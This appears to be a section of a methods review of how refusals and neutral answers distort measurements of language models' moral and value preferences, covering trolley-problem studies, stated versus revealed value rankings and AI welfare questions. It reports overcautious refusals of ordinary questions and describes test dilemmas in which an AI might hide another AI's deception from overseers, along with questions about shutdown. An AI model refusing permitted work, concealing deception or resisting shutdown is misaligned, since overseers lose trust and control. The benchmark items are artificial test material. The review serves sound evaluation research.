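Khan and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o, compare job applicants' cover letters that expressed different cultural values, using scales of four, five and six points. The average ratings varied only modestly with the scale, with a standard deviation between 0.03 and 0.09 on a range from 0 to 1. A midpoint evidently matters much more for some questions than for others.

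The neutral options also had different meanings. The scale used by Khan and colleagues offered "No preference", so a model that wanted to refuse had to state indifference instead. The test used by Marcuzzi and colleagues offered "Prefer not to answer", so an indifferent model had to refuse. Offering both answers would separate the two cases, much like the distinction between "equal" and "depends" in the dilemmas about AI risk in a later section.

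Asking about one thing at a time can itself change the results. Radharapu and colleagues had models judge opposing texts either side by side or separately. Neutral results were more common with separate judgements in 28 of 30 combinations of model and dataset. For Claude 3.5 Haiku on questions with conflicting answers, the neutral rate was 60 per cent with separate judgements and below 1 per cent side by side. Similarly, most of the models that Marcuzzi and colleagues tested showed much smaller gaps when a question concerned only one group. Some of the preference measured in a comparison may therefore result from the comparison itself.

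The two studies' findings on reasoning are harder to reconcile. The nationality study's first author said that reasoning brought exchange rates closer to equality, but Marcuzzi and colleagues found that it usually widened the parity gap when a model compared two groups. Llama 3.1 70B's gap on RedditBias was 75 points with reasoning and 22 without. Marcuzzi and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model rationalise a bias.

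Order effects are another possible explanation. On StereoSet and RedditBias, gpt-oss-120b had gaps of 65 and 77 with reasoning and about zero without it. A model that always answered "A" would also have gaps of about zero. Reasoning might therefore have widened the gaps by making the model attend to the options, rather than by strengthening its bias. In a question about lives, the same attention could lead it to treat people as having equal worth.

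### Requiring the midpoint in both orders

An average of 0.50 can also come from order effects, even on a scale with a midpoint. In *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, Nikolaev (2026) asks models about issues on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether to keep nuclear power stations or how the law should treat sex work. The model expresses support for one of two positions on a five-point scale. To avoid mistaking order effects for indifference, he counts a model as indifferent only if it picks the midpoint whichever position is listed first.

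Suppose that 1 means strong support for the position listed first, 5 means strong support for the one listed second, and 3 is neutral. The following answers show what the rule adds to an average:

| Answer with X first | Answer with Y first | Average support for X, from 0 to 1 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | Stated neutrality |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | Order effect |
| 2 | 4 | 0.75 | Consistent support for X |
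| 3 | 2 | 0.38 | Neutral once, leaning to Y once |

GPT-4o's answers about nationalities pass this test for all 55 pairs, because it chose the midpoint every time in both directions. A habit of favouring the first country can't explain its scores on the five-point scale, though it could still hide preferences on the four-point scale.

The rule can't exclude a habit of choosing the middle of a scale, because the midpoint stays in place when the options swap. The bias tests have a similar weakness, since "Prefer not to answer" always came last. But the models in Nikolaev's study rarely declared neutrality, though every question allowed it, and were often incoherent instead. If GPT-4o behaves like those models, it always answered "No preference" more because the questions concerned nationality and human life than because of a general tendency to choose the midpoint.

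## Refusals counted as moral answers: GPT-4o and the trolley problem

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. Pulling a lever would divert it to a side track, where it would kill one person. In the footbridge dilemma, the trolley is also heading for five people, but the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path, which would kill him.

Philosophers use the two dilemmas to contrast two kinds of moral theory. Utilitarians want the least overall harm, which favors both pulling the lever and pushing the man. Deontologists hold that people have rights that nobody may violate, even to reduce overall harm, which counts against pushing the man and possibly against pulling the lever. Each dilemma is a choice between acting and not acting, so researchers can treat a language model's "yes" or "no" as a preference, just as they would an "A" or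 a "B".

### A reasoning model that said yes more often

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. They put each dilemma to each model 1,000 times. The prompt named the dilemma, asked "Should I pull the lever?" or "Should I push the person off the bridge?", and allowed only a yes or no and the number of people who would die. They used the number to check that the model had understood.

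Many replies picked neither side despite the forced choice. The researchers separated outright refusals from evasive replies, which discussed the dilemma without answering. The table gives percentages.

| Dilemma | Model | Yes | No | Evasive | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | GPT-4o | 41.5 | 30.7 | 26.1 | 1.7 |
| Trolley | o1-mini | 99.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Footbridge | GPT-4o | 0.0 | 89.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
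| Footbridge | o1-mini | 40.1 | 19.4 | 7.4 | 33.1 |

Pfeffer and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT gives "decisively more utilitarian" answers as its abilities grow. They put the change at close to 60 percentage points. This figure excludes refusals, which they attributed to content restrictions, but includes evasive replies.

How we treat non-answers matters most on the footbridge problem. The difference between the models is 40 points if we count every reply, 60 if we drop refusals and 67 if we also drop evasive replies. On the trolley problem, the same three treatments give 58, 57 and 43 points. The reasoning model comes out as more utilitarian each time, so the treatment of non-answers affects the size of the difference but not its direction. Changing the question weakened this result more than changing how non-answers were treated.

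### Seven ways to ask about a lever

*ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* reports that two weeks after its release in 2022, ChatGPT argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one person to save five when researchers worded the same question differently.

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the comparison with four models. GPT-4o, the same version as before, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini answer without reasoning first. The reasoning models were o3 and o3-mini, because OpenAI had retired o1-mini. On 5 March 2026 he sent each original prompt to each model 1,000 times. On the trolley problem, GPT-4o said yes 30.3 per cent of the time and gave a non-answer 49.0 per cent.

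Nine days later he tried four wordings of both dilemmas, 100 times each: the original, one that asked for "No or Yes", one that described the dilemma in full, and one that asked whether the action was "morally permissible". He also tried three more wordings of the trolley problem. The table shows GPT-4o's replies, and the last column leaves out non-answers.

| Wording | Pull | Don't pull | Non-answer | Pull, as % of answers |
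|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ("Should I pull the lever?") | 14 | 17 | 69 | 45 |
| Original, "No or Yes" | 14 | 14 | 72 | 50 |
| Dilemma described | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Dilemma described, "No or Yes" | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| "Is it morally permissible…?" | 99 | 1 | 0 | 99 |
| "Should you pull the lever?" | 38 | 59 | 3 | 39 |
| "Should I NOT pull the lever?" | 55 | 1 | 44 | 98 |

Himmelreich concludes that GPT-4o's low rate of yes answers comes from safety refusals, which are triggered when a user asks for advice and mask a utilitarian disposition. The other three models also said yes at least 94 per cent of the time when he described the dilemma or asked about permissibility.

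Himmelreich's data clearly show that the 14 per cent figure does not measure opposition to pulling the lever, but they are less clear about what caused the refusals. The described version still asks "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o answered it every time, so a request for advice isn't enough to cause a refusal. Mentioning the dilemma only by name may contribute, since some of GPT-4o's replies to the original asked which version of the problem the user meant, and a description makes that clear. The demand for a number of deaths could be another cause, since the reworded prompts printed in Himmelreich's supplement omit it.

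Rewording the question as "Should you pull the lever?" removed almost all the non-answers, but GPT-4o then opposed pulling the lever 59 times out of 97. This result fits poorly with the idea that GPT-4o has a hidden utilitarian disposition.

The question about permissibility is also weaker, because someone can consistently think that a bystander may pull the lever without thinking that he should. GPT-4o-mini, for example, never refused in the footbridge case. It said yes to "Should I push?" between 0 and 7 per cent of the time, but called pushing permissible 92 per cent of the time.

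Himmelreich uses GPT-4o-mini as a counterexample to Pfeffer and colleagues because it answered yes to the original trolley question 99.2 per cent of the time without any reasoning. He admits in a footnote that this model is hard to interpret. When he reversed the meaning of the answers, so that "yes" meant leaving the lever alone, it still answered yes 91 per cent of the time. Its answers to the trolley problem may therefore reflect a bias towards answering "yes", whatever the word means. GPT-4 may be a better counterexample. It also lacks a separate reasoning stage, and Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim found it "outright utilitarian" on the trolley problem and similar dilemmas.

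### How a refusal becomes a vote against pulling

The share of all replies that say yes combines two quantities:

yes rate = share of queries answered × share of answers that are yes

For GPT-4o and the original wording on 14 March, the yes rate is 0.31 × 0.45 = 0.14. A model that answers only 14 per cent of the time but always favours pulling the lever would have the same yes rate, as would one that always answers and opposes pulling 86 per cent of the time. Using the yes rate to measure how utilitarian a model is therefore counts every refusal as an answer against pulling.

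The next table applies the treatments from the earlier worked example to the same 100 replies. It converts each share into a gap between the utilities of pulling and not pulling the lever, with a combined spread of 1.

| What happens to the 69 non-answers | Share for pulling (%) | Gap in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as votes against | 14 | −1.08 |
| Drop them | 45 | −0.12 |
| Half-win coding | 48.5 | −0.04 |
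| Count them all as votes for | 83 | 0.95 |

Dropping the refusals removes the apparent opposition, but it leaves GPT-4o evenly divided, far from the 99 or 100 per cent it reached under other wordings. The small sample of 31 answers doesn't explain the difference, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 29 to 62 per cent.

Even the most generous treatment reaches only 83 per cent, because 17 replies said no. These look like real answers, since typical ones from the larger run were "No, 5 people will die" and "No, 5", which correctly state the consequence of leaving the lever alone. Refusals therefore can't account for the whole difference between wordings. Describing the dilemma must also have changed replies where GPT-4o was already taking a side. A statistical correction for missing answers estimates what a model would have said to the same prompt, so it could not have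 predicted the result for a different one.

Dropping the non-answers works much better for o3. On the original trolley question, 86 of its responses were yes, 14 were non-answers and none were no, so the share for pulling the lever is 100 per cent once the non-answers are dropped. When Himmelreich described the dilemma, 94 responses were yes and again none were no.

### Which answers a rewording releases on the footbridge

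Under all four wordings, GPT-4o never said yes to pushing the man, and it said no 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Here a yes rate of zero does reflect opposition, because GPT-4o almost never refused to answer.

The reasoning models refused far more often. All figures are percentages of 100 replies.

| Wording | o3-mini: yes | o3-mini: no | o3-mini: refusal | o3: yes | o3: no | o3: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
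| Original | 2 | 12 | 86 | 5 | 40 | 55 |
| Original, "No or Yes" | 2 | 46 | 52 | 6 | 66 | 28 |
| Dilemma described | 71 | 29 | 0 | 43 | 27 | 30 |
| "Is it morally permissible…?" | 53 | 47 | 0 | 9 | 88 | 3 |

o3-mini said yes to pushing in only 2 per cent of replies, which makes it look as strongly against pushing as GPT-4o. When the prompt described the dilemma, it favoured pushing in 71 per cent of replies. If it would have answered the original prompt the same way, then of every 100 replies it withheld 69 of 71 yes answers and 17 of 29 no answers. The answers would then be missing not at random, which is plausible because a safeguard against encouraging violence should block "yes, push him" more often than "no".

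Reversing the order of "Yes" and "No" cut o3-mini's refusals by 34 percentage points and raised its "No" answers by the same amount. For o3, refusals fell by 27 points and "No" answers rose by 26. A researcher who reversed the order to get past the refusals would report that 4 per cent of o3-mini's answers favour pushing, while one who described the dilemma would report 71 per cent. Both would get more answers, but they couldn't tell from the answers alone which set was closer to the preferences behind the original refusals.

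Himmelreich writes that the original prompt understates the reasoning models' utilitarian answers by an order of magnitude, which is true of the described version. But asking o3 about permissibility removed nearly all its refusals and left its yes rate at 9 per cent.

Rewording has also reduced refusals in questions about bias. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), Gemma 2 9B abstained on 99.2 per cent of one set of yes-or-no questions when they were asked directly, but on only 3.4 per cent when an easy puzzle supplied the cues. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained more often on a set of dilemmas after rewording, from no abstentions with direct questions to 9.4 per cent with a hard puzzle.

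### Two programs that disagree about refusals

Some replies began "I'm sorry, but I can't" and then discussed the dilemma at length. Himmelreich's main classifier followed Pfeffer and colleagues in counting these as "other" and only short, bare replies as refusals. A stricter classifier counted any reply with refusal language as a refusal.

The strict classifier labelled 436 of GPT-4o's 1,000 trolley replies as refusals, while the main one labelled 137 as refusals and moved the other 299 to "other". Both classifiers counted 303 yes answers and 207 no answers, and Himmelreich says the choice of classifier does not affect his main findings.

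The choice of classifier would affect a study that treats the two kinds of non-answer differently, as Pfeffer and colleagues did in their graph. If only the refusals are dropped, the yes share is 303 out of 863, or 35 per cent, with the main classifier and 303 out of 564, or 54 per cent, with the strict one. The shares differ by 19 points even though the two classifiers never disagree on whether a reply is a yes or a no.

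Even with newer models and better classifiers, the boundary between making a choice and not making one remains unclear. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) asked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to state in their own words what they would do in 20 moral dilemmas, without giving them answer options. Two judge models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then classified about 23,000 replies. The judges agreed on which choice the model had made in 97.5 per cent of them. Among the replies that both judges scored, they disagreed on 159, always about whether the model had made a choice rather than which one.

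A judge can also refuse to answer. The Anthropic judge refused to score 294 replies, all about two veterinary dilemmas. The OpenAI judge found that 291 of these favoured the side with the better balance of costs and benefits. A researcher who used only the Anthropic judge and dropped the unscored replies would lose a nearly unanimous set of answers because the judge refused, not the model under study. Huang keeps the two dilemmas out of the main comparison. Some of the tested models also refused to answer them. In the yes-or-no and labelled-choice tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning refused every query about these two dilemmas and none about the other 18, while GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning answered them all.

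### The same model nine days later

GPT-4o's yes rate fell from 30.3 to 14 per cent between Himmelreich's two sessions, even though the prompt and model version were the same. Adding the earlier figures from Pfeffer and colleagues, who also used that version, shows where most of the change took place.

| Session | Yes (%) | No (%) | Non-answer (%) | Yes, as % of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfeffer and colleagues | 41.5 | 30.7 | 27.8 | 57 |
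| Himmelreich, 5 March 2026 | 30.3 | 20.7 | 49.0 | 59 |
| Himmelreich, 14 March 2026 | 14 | 17 | 69 | 45 |

Between the first two sessions, the yes rate fell by 11 points because GPT-4o answered less often. The balance between yes and no answers hardly changed. If that balance had also stayed constant over the following nine days, the rise in non-answers alone would have reduced the yes rate to about 18 per cent. The remaining 4-point drop could be chance, since the last session had only 31 answers. Someone tracking only the yes rate would have reported that GPT-4o was becoming less utilitarian.

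The yes rate was stable within the 5 March session, at between 30.0 and 30.4 per cent in each quarter. Himmelreich suggests that OpenAI may have changed a safety filter that operates outside the model, though he can't rule out other changes to the way the company runs the model. A filter seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because one would expect it to add mostly bare refusals. Those rose from 14 to 21 per cent, but longer evasive replies rose from 35 to 48 per cent. Each reply from OpenAI comes with a code that identifies the server configuration. Himmelreich did not record these codes, which might have settled the question.

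*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) calls this kind of change version drift, in which the provider keeps the model but changes how it is delivered. In product drift, the provider replaces the model but keeps the name. Neither change is visible in a reply. Drift can also appear from one day to the next. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), every model's scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day.

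But drift is sometimes small. Huang sent identical prompts to Claude Haiku 4.5 four weeks apart and to Claude Sonnet 4.5 two weeks apart, and got the same answer at least 97.5 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer only 85.6 per cent of the time over 3 to 14 days, but its average position barely changed.

Himmelreich's comparison between wordings is more reliable than his comparison between dates, because he tested all the wordings on the same day. A researcher who asks a question in March and rewords it in April could mistake a change in the model for an improvement due to the new wording.

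### Is a refusal a moral stance?

Some researchers think refusals are answers and shouldn't be treated as missing data. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes refusals as embedding moral judgements that reflect a system's values, and *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026) uses them to diagnose how developers aligned a system. Pfeffer and colleagues make the milder claim that evasive replies may acknowledge that a question is ethically ambiguous. A person who won't say whether to pull the lever because she thinks nobody may weigh one life against five has a moral position, and treating her reply as missing would remove that position from the data.

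Himmelreich responds that GPT-4o's non-answers to "Should I pull the lever?" are a reaction to the framing of the question, not a moral judgement. They disappear under other wordings, which is good evidence against a principled objection to weighing lives. Such an objection should apply equally when the user spells out the dilemma, but GPT-4o then chose to pull the lever in all 200 replies.

Some refusals also result from misunderstanding. In the data from Pfeffer and colleagues, Himmelreich found 28 replies in which o1-mini treated the footbridge question as a real crisis and directed the user to mental health services. Those replies address the user's safety but not whether pushing one person to save five is right.

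The reasons models give don't help much in deciding whether a refusal counts as a moral answer. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted refusals of harmful requests by whether the model cited ethics, its developer's policy, a lack of ability or nothing at all. Most of the 16 models they tested mainly cited ethics, but GPT-4o's refusals of the trolley question, such as "I'm sorry, I can't answer that", give no reason.

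Models may refuse a request even when their responses address the moral reasons for helping. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked models to help evade rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that allowed a justified exception. The models refused 75.4 per cent of the requests, although they engaged with why the rule should not apply in 57.5 per cent of cases. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a similar separation inside open models, where the activity that marks refusal points in a different direction from the activity that marks moral judgement. According to the paper, this alone does not show that refusals ignore moral content.

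A weaker version of the objection is still possible: a model might be willing to judge the dilemma but think it wrong to tell a user to kill someone. Such a model should decline when a user asks "Should I?" but answer when the user asks what is permissible. GPT-4o doesn't fit this pattern, because it readily advised pulling the lever once the dilemma was described. o3 fits it better in the footbridge case. With the dilemma described, it refused to advise the user 30 per cent of the time but refused to judge whether pushing was permissible only 3 per cent of the time. If its refusals to advise reflect a moral stance, that stance is about giving advice, so counting them as a "no" to pushing would still record the wrong answer.

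## Dropping "equal" and "depends": dilemmas about AI risk

Researchers also test whether a language model acts on the values it claims to hold. They compare its stated preferences (the principles it endorses when asked directly) with its revealed preferences (the principles implied by its choices in particular situations). *Alignment Revisited* (2025) makes this distinction and treats a gap between the two as a concern wherever models help with medical, legal or financial decisions. To measure the gap, researchers have to rank the same values twice and decide each time how to handle non-answers.

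### Sixteen values, ranked in two ways

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, took 16 values, including Truthfulness, Privacy, Care, Protection and Creativity, from principles published by OpenAI and Anthropic. To get stated preferences, they asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old, which of two values was more important. They asked about 120 pairs in both orders and five wordings, for a total of 1,200 questions. Each question included an instruction to output only one of the two values.

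The revealed preferences come from AIRiskDilemmas, a set of short stories in which the model is an AI system that must choose between two actions. In one, it discovers that another AI has been manipulating its test results, but shutting that AI down would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. The model must decide whether to hide the deception in its report. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and listed the values that support each action. The models answered 3,000 of the dilemmas, again under a forced choice.

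Each choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action over those behind the other one. Chiu and colleagues turn the wins into a ranking with Elo ratings, a system from chess. If values A and B have ratings r(A) and r(B), the expected score of A against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r(B) − r(A)) / 400))

After each comparison, A's rating changes by K × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the step size. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. A draw in chess has a result of ½, so Elo already counts a draw as half a win.

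To compare the two rankings, the researchers use Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a value's two ranks and n is the number of values. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. It was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked Privacy 14th when asked about it directly and first in the dilemmas, a difference of 13 that alone lowers each correlation by about 0.25.

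With only 16 values, two unrelated rankings will have a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5 about one time in 20. The two negative figures therefore suggest that the rankings are unrelated, not that they are opposed.

The forced rankings from the dilemmas do seem to carry some information. Across 28 models, those that ranked Privacy higher tended to be safer on HarmBench, a separate test of harmful behaviour (correlation 0.51), and those that ranked Care higher tended to be less safe (−0.48). Six of the 16 values correlated significantly with safety on HarmBench, when chance alone would produce about one.

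*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a preference counts as revealed only if the model has to perform the task it chooses. By that standard, an answer of "Action 1" to a written dilemma is still a stated preference, so the comparison here is between abstract and detailed questions.

### A neutral option for 24 models

In *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, Nottingham noted that Chiu and colleagues had compared the two rankings for only two models. Nottingham planned to compare them for more than 20, and in the same post identified as a "binary forced-choice prompt apologist". In the study that followed, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models and found that the forced choice strongly affects the result.

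Mahajan and colleagues added two neutral answers, "Equal" and "Depends", to both the stated questions and the dilemmas. The stated questions asked which of two values should generally take priority when they conflict. A model could pick either value, say that they deserve equal weight, or say that it depends or that it can't decide. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies to the dilemmas, and the researchers dropped every neutral reply before computing a ranking.

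Between 48.2 and 100 per cent of replies to the stated comparisons were neutral, depending on the model. If all 1,200 questions produced a readable reply, dropping the neutral ones left about 620 answers for ranking 16 values in the most decisive model, and none in a model that was always neutral.

When given dilemmas, Llama models mostly picked an action, while some Mistral models almost never did. A dilemma describes a situation, which a bare pair of values does not. If models answered "depends" only because the question left out too much, we would expect them to choose once they had the details. That fits the Llama models but not these Mistral ones. However, a three-sentence dilemma may still leave out too much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also instructed to write dilemmas that "have no definite answer", so a neutral reply may be right.

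Offering both "equal" and "depends" could help separate indifference from other reasons for not choosing, but dropping both answers loses that information. Counting "equal" as a tie and dropping only "depends" would make more sense.

### Where the neutral option goes

Mahajan and colleagues measured agreement between the rankings with the neutral option in different places:

| Stated questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
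|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Scattered across models |
| Neutral option, neutral replies dropped | Forced | Higher; for Llama 3.1 405B, up from about 0.2 to 0.7 |
| Neutral option, neutral replies dropped | Neutral option, neutral replies dropped | Near zero or negative |

A researcher could therefore use the same answers to the dilemmas to report either that Llama 3.1 405B's choices bear little relation to its stated values or that they follow those values fairly closely.

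More capable models also showed closer agreement, but only when the neutral option was offered for stated preferences alone. The correlation between capability and agreement was 0.58 across 16 models (p = 0.02). If the tests in the three conditions were independent, at least one would reach p = 0.02 by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Dropping neutral answers could also create this correlation if capability affects how often a model is neutral, because rankings based on fewer answers are noisier and noise lowers agreement.

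### Are the dropped replies weak preferences?

Mahajan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the neutral option, which filters out the noise that forced answers add to the ranking when a model has only a weak preference between two values.

Survey researchers have long argued over whether this works with people. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) analysed nine experiments and found that leaving out a "no opinion" option did not make the recorded attitudes less reliable. The option attracted people who put little effort into answering, which suggests that it can hide real opinions. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (Elkjær and Wlezien, 2024) returned to the question with 4,810 Americans. People who had a "don't know" option and still took a side were more confident in their answers, as the filter explanation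 predicts. On some issues the option also changed estimates of public opinion, generally by one to three percentage points.

A model's neutral reply is unlikely to come from laziness. Berinsky, cited by Elkjær and Wlezien, found that people say "don't know" to avoid giving socially unacceptable answers on subjects such as racial integration, which may be a closer human parallel. Such "don't know" replies can conceal strong preferences.

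The filter explanation also has an arithmetical problem. Suppose a model ranks the 16 values consistently but answers 48 per cent of the stated questions at random. Each value appears in 150 questions, so most of the randomness averages out, and the ranking by wins would still correlate with the true order at about 0.98. If 90 per cent of the answers were random, the correlation would be about 0.6. Random answers would have to make up about 96 per cent of the total to lower a correlation with the dilemmas from 0.7 to 0.2.

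Random guessing could therefore explain the improvement for a model that is almost always neutral, but not for one that is neutral half the time. For the second model, the forced answers to the skipped questions must lean consistently in some direction that the dilemmas don't share. Elkjær and Wlezien raise a similar possibility for people, who may fall back on a rough rule when they have no opinion. A model might, for example, favour whichever value sounds more like a moral principle. Dropping such answers could still be justified, even though they would not be random.

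*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare replies from two anonymous models, were more common between closely matched models. The correlation between the tie rate and the winning margin was −0.575. This is some evidence that neutral answers mark close comparisons, which supports the filter explanation, but the paper also warns that dropping ties makes differences look larger.

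*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used other data from the site and reached a different conclusion. Draws were about 1.4 times as likely when the user's question was very easy or had an objective answer, but the gap between the two models' ratings had almost no effect. Ignoring draws improved predictions of later results by 1 to 3 per cent. The two studies' tie rates can't measure the same thing, because ties make up 21.1 per cent of votes in a typical close pairing in one study and 30 to 40 per cent of all votes in the other. If models' neutral replies resemble these draws, they are weak evidence of how strong a preference is, and dropping them may improve a ranking.

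As a control, Tang and colleagues also deleted the same number of results at random. The accuracy of the predictions hardly changed, so the improvement came from removing draws rather than from having fewer results. A researcher could run a similar control on the stated values by deleting forced answers at random until as many remained as after dropping neutral replies. The forced answers to the questions that a model later skipped would be even more informative. If a ranking based on them alone had no relation to the dilemmas, the filter explanation would gain support. If the relation were consistently negative, the skipped answers would be missing not at random.

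### Four values in reverse order

An example with invented numbers shows why a higher correlation isn't conclusive. A model compares each pair of the values Privacy, Truthfulness, Care and Learning ten times. The table shows its answers when it has to choose, and the answers that remain when it is also allowed to be neutral and the researcher drops the neutral replies. The first number in each cell is how often the model chose the value named first.

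| Pair | Forced answers | Left after dropping |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and Truthfulness | 6–4 | 1–2 |
| Privacy and Care | 7–3 | 1–2 |
| Privacy and Learning | 8–2 | 1–2 |
| Truthfulness and Care | 6–4 | 1–2 |
| Truthfulness and Learning | 7–3 | 1–2 |
| Care and Learning | 6–4 | 1–2 |

With forced answers, Privacy wins 21 of its 30 comparisons, Truthfulness 17, Care 13 and Learning 9. When "equal" and "depends" answers are allowed and then dropped, each value has 9 comparisons left, of which Privacy wins 3, Truthfulness 4, Care 5 and Learning 6. The order reverses even though the model picks the same value in each remaining comparison as it did when forced. This happens because the model mostly gave neutral answers where it would otherwise have picked the value that ranks higher under forced answers, perhaps because it chooses Privacy by default but treats the right answer as depending on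 the situation.

Dropping the "equal" and "depends" answers changes the correlation from 1 to −1 if Privacy ranks first and Learning last in the dilemmas, and from −1 to 1 if the order of the four values is reversed. In the second case, the researcher may conclude that the neutral option has filtered out noise, though the stated answers are the same in both cases.

A ranking can also change when every remaining answer agrees with the forced majority. Suppose only six answers remain, one choosing Privacy over Truthfulness and five choosing Care over Learning. If all four values start at a rating of 1,500 and K is 32, Care finishes at 1,567, Privacy at 1,516, Truthfulness at 1,484 and Learning at 1,433. Care now ranks above Privacy, although Privacy beat it 7–3 when the model had to choose. No remaining answer compares a value in one pair with a value in the other, so the two pairs share a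 scale only because all four values started at the same rating.

Mahajan and colleagues exclude models that are neutral more than 99 per cent of the time. This removes the rankings based on the fewest answers, but with 1,200 stated questions it would still admit a model that gave only 12 answers. That is too few to connect 16 values, which takes at least 15 comparisons.

### Why the same rule fails on the dilemmas

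The agreement between the rankings disappeared when "equal" and "depends" replies to the dilemmas were dropped as well. Mahajan and colleagues attribute this to high rates of neutral replies. If dropping these replies removed only weak preferences, the rankings should have agreed more closely.

Missing answers are a bigger problem for the dilemmas than for the stated questions, because a stated answer compares two values directly, whereas a dilemma sets one group of values against another. In one example from Chiu and colleagues, an AI can downplay the risks of another system, which Care and Protection support, or report them accurately, which Protection, Professionalism and Truthfulness support. Either choice counts as both a win and a loss for Protection. A choice to report the risks also can't show whether the model gives more weight to Truthfulness or to Professionalism. Thousands of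 dilemmas may average out these ambiguities, but a model that is neutral 99 per cent of the time leaves only 30 dilemmas with a usable answer.

Dropping these answers also means that the models are no longer ranked on the same set of dilemmas. Suppose one model takes a side only when an action involves an outright lie. Truthfulness will win almost all of its remaining comparisons, even if the model would often have put Care first in the dropped dilemmas. Another model may take a side only in cases about private data. The two rankings would then reflect which dilemmas each model decided as well as which values it puts first.

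If too few answers remained, the correlations would scatter around zero, and some would be negative by chance. Selection could push them below zero systematically. The Llama models are the best test of these explanations, because they mostly picked an action and so lost few dilemmas. If their agreement also collapsed, a shortage of answers could not be the reason. Another useful test, missing from the three conditions, would force the stated answers and offer the neutral option only in the dilemmas.

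There is some evidence against a strong selection effect. Marcuzzi and colleagues also dropped neutral answers, and they reported that the remaining answers closely resembled forced ones. Llama 3.1 70B's choices about who should receive a benefit were a clear exception.

The filter explanation could still hold if nearly all preferences in the dilemmas are weak, which is plausible because the stories were written to have no definite answer. But the favourable result would then be harder to explain for the models that almost never chose. Their forced rankings consist almost entirely of answers that the filter would discard, so any agreement between those rankings and the models' stated values would mean that weak preferences contain useful information.

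Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking into its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and telling it to choose the action supported by the higher-ranked value. This did not reliably bring the two rankings closer. The models may have ignored the instruction, but even a model that followed it perfectly might not reproduce its stated ranking, because the rule compares only the highest-ranked value on each side, while the Elo calculation also credits every other value that supports the chosen action. Simulating a model that always follows the rule would show how high the correlation between the two rankings could go.

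Researchers still use AIRiskDilemmas without a neutral option. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) infers each choice from the probabilities of the two permitted answers, and shuffles their order to reduce position bias. It ranks the values and also calculates a misalignment score, the percentage of relevant dilemmas in which the model takes a risky action such as deceiving its overseers. Suppose a model with a neutral option would take the risky action in 4 dilemmas out of 100, avoid it in 16 and answer "depends" in 80. Dropping the neutral replies would give a score of 20 per cent. Forcing the model to choose in those 80 dilemmas could give a score anywhere from 4 to 84 per cent.

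## Refusals that are not random: welfare outcomes and donation advice

Dropping non-answers does more harm when they are more common for some models, question formats or options than for others. If the rates were equal, dropping them would mostly reduce precision. A study of AI welfare shows how much non-answer rates vary across models and formats, and a study of donation advice shows how closely non-answers can follow a model's preferences.

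### Fifteen outcomes in five formats

Researchers on AI welfare, who study whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, sometimes ask models what they prefer for themselves. Their findings disagree, but they have used different outcomes, models and question formats. In August 2026 a single researcher, working in a short research sprint, kept the outcomes and models fixed and varied only the format. The 15 outcomes included shutdown, the loss of memory between conversations and the freedom to leave a distressing interaction. Eight models faced them in five formats, with five repetitions:

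- a forced choice between two outcomes
- a prediction of what the model would pick in that forced choice
- a scale in words that makes an outcome more intense in five steps, to find where the model changes its answer
- a similar scale in numbers
- a direct request for an exchange rate between outcomes

The researcher sorted every reply by kind before scoring any. The table gives the percentage of each kind, with deflections and hedges combined as "evasive".

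| Model | Usable | Malformed | Refusal | Evasive | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 37.1 | 54.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| Claude | 63.3 | 14.7 | 18.4 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama | 91.1 | 8.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek | 98.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Kimi | 98.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| GLM | 98.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Gemini | 99.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
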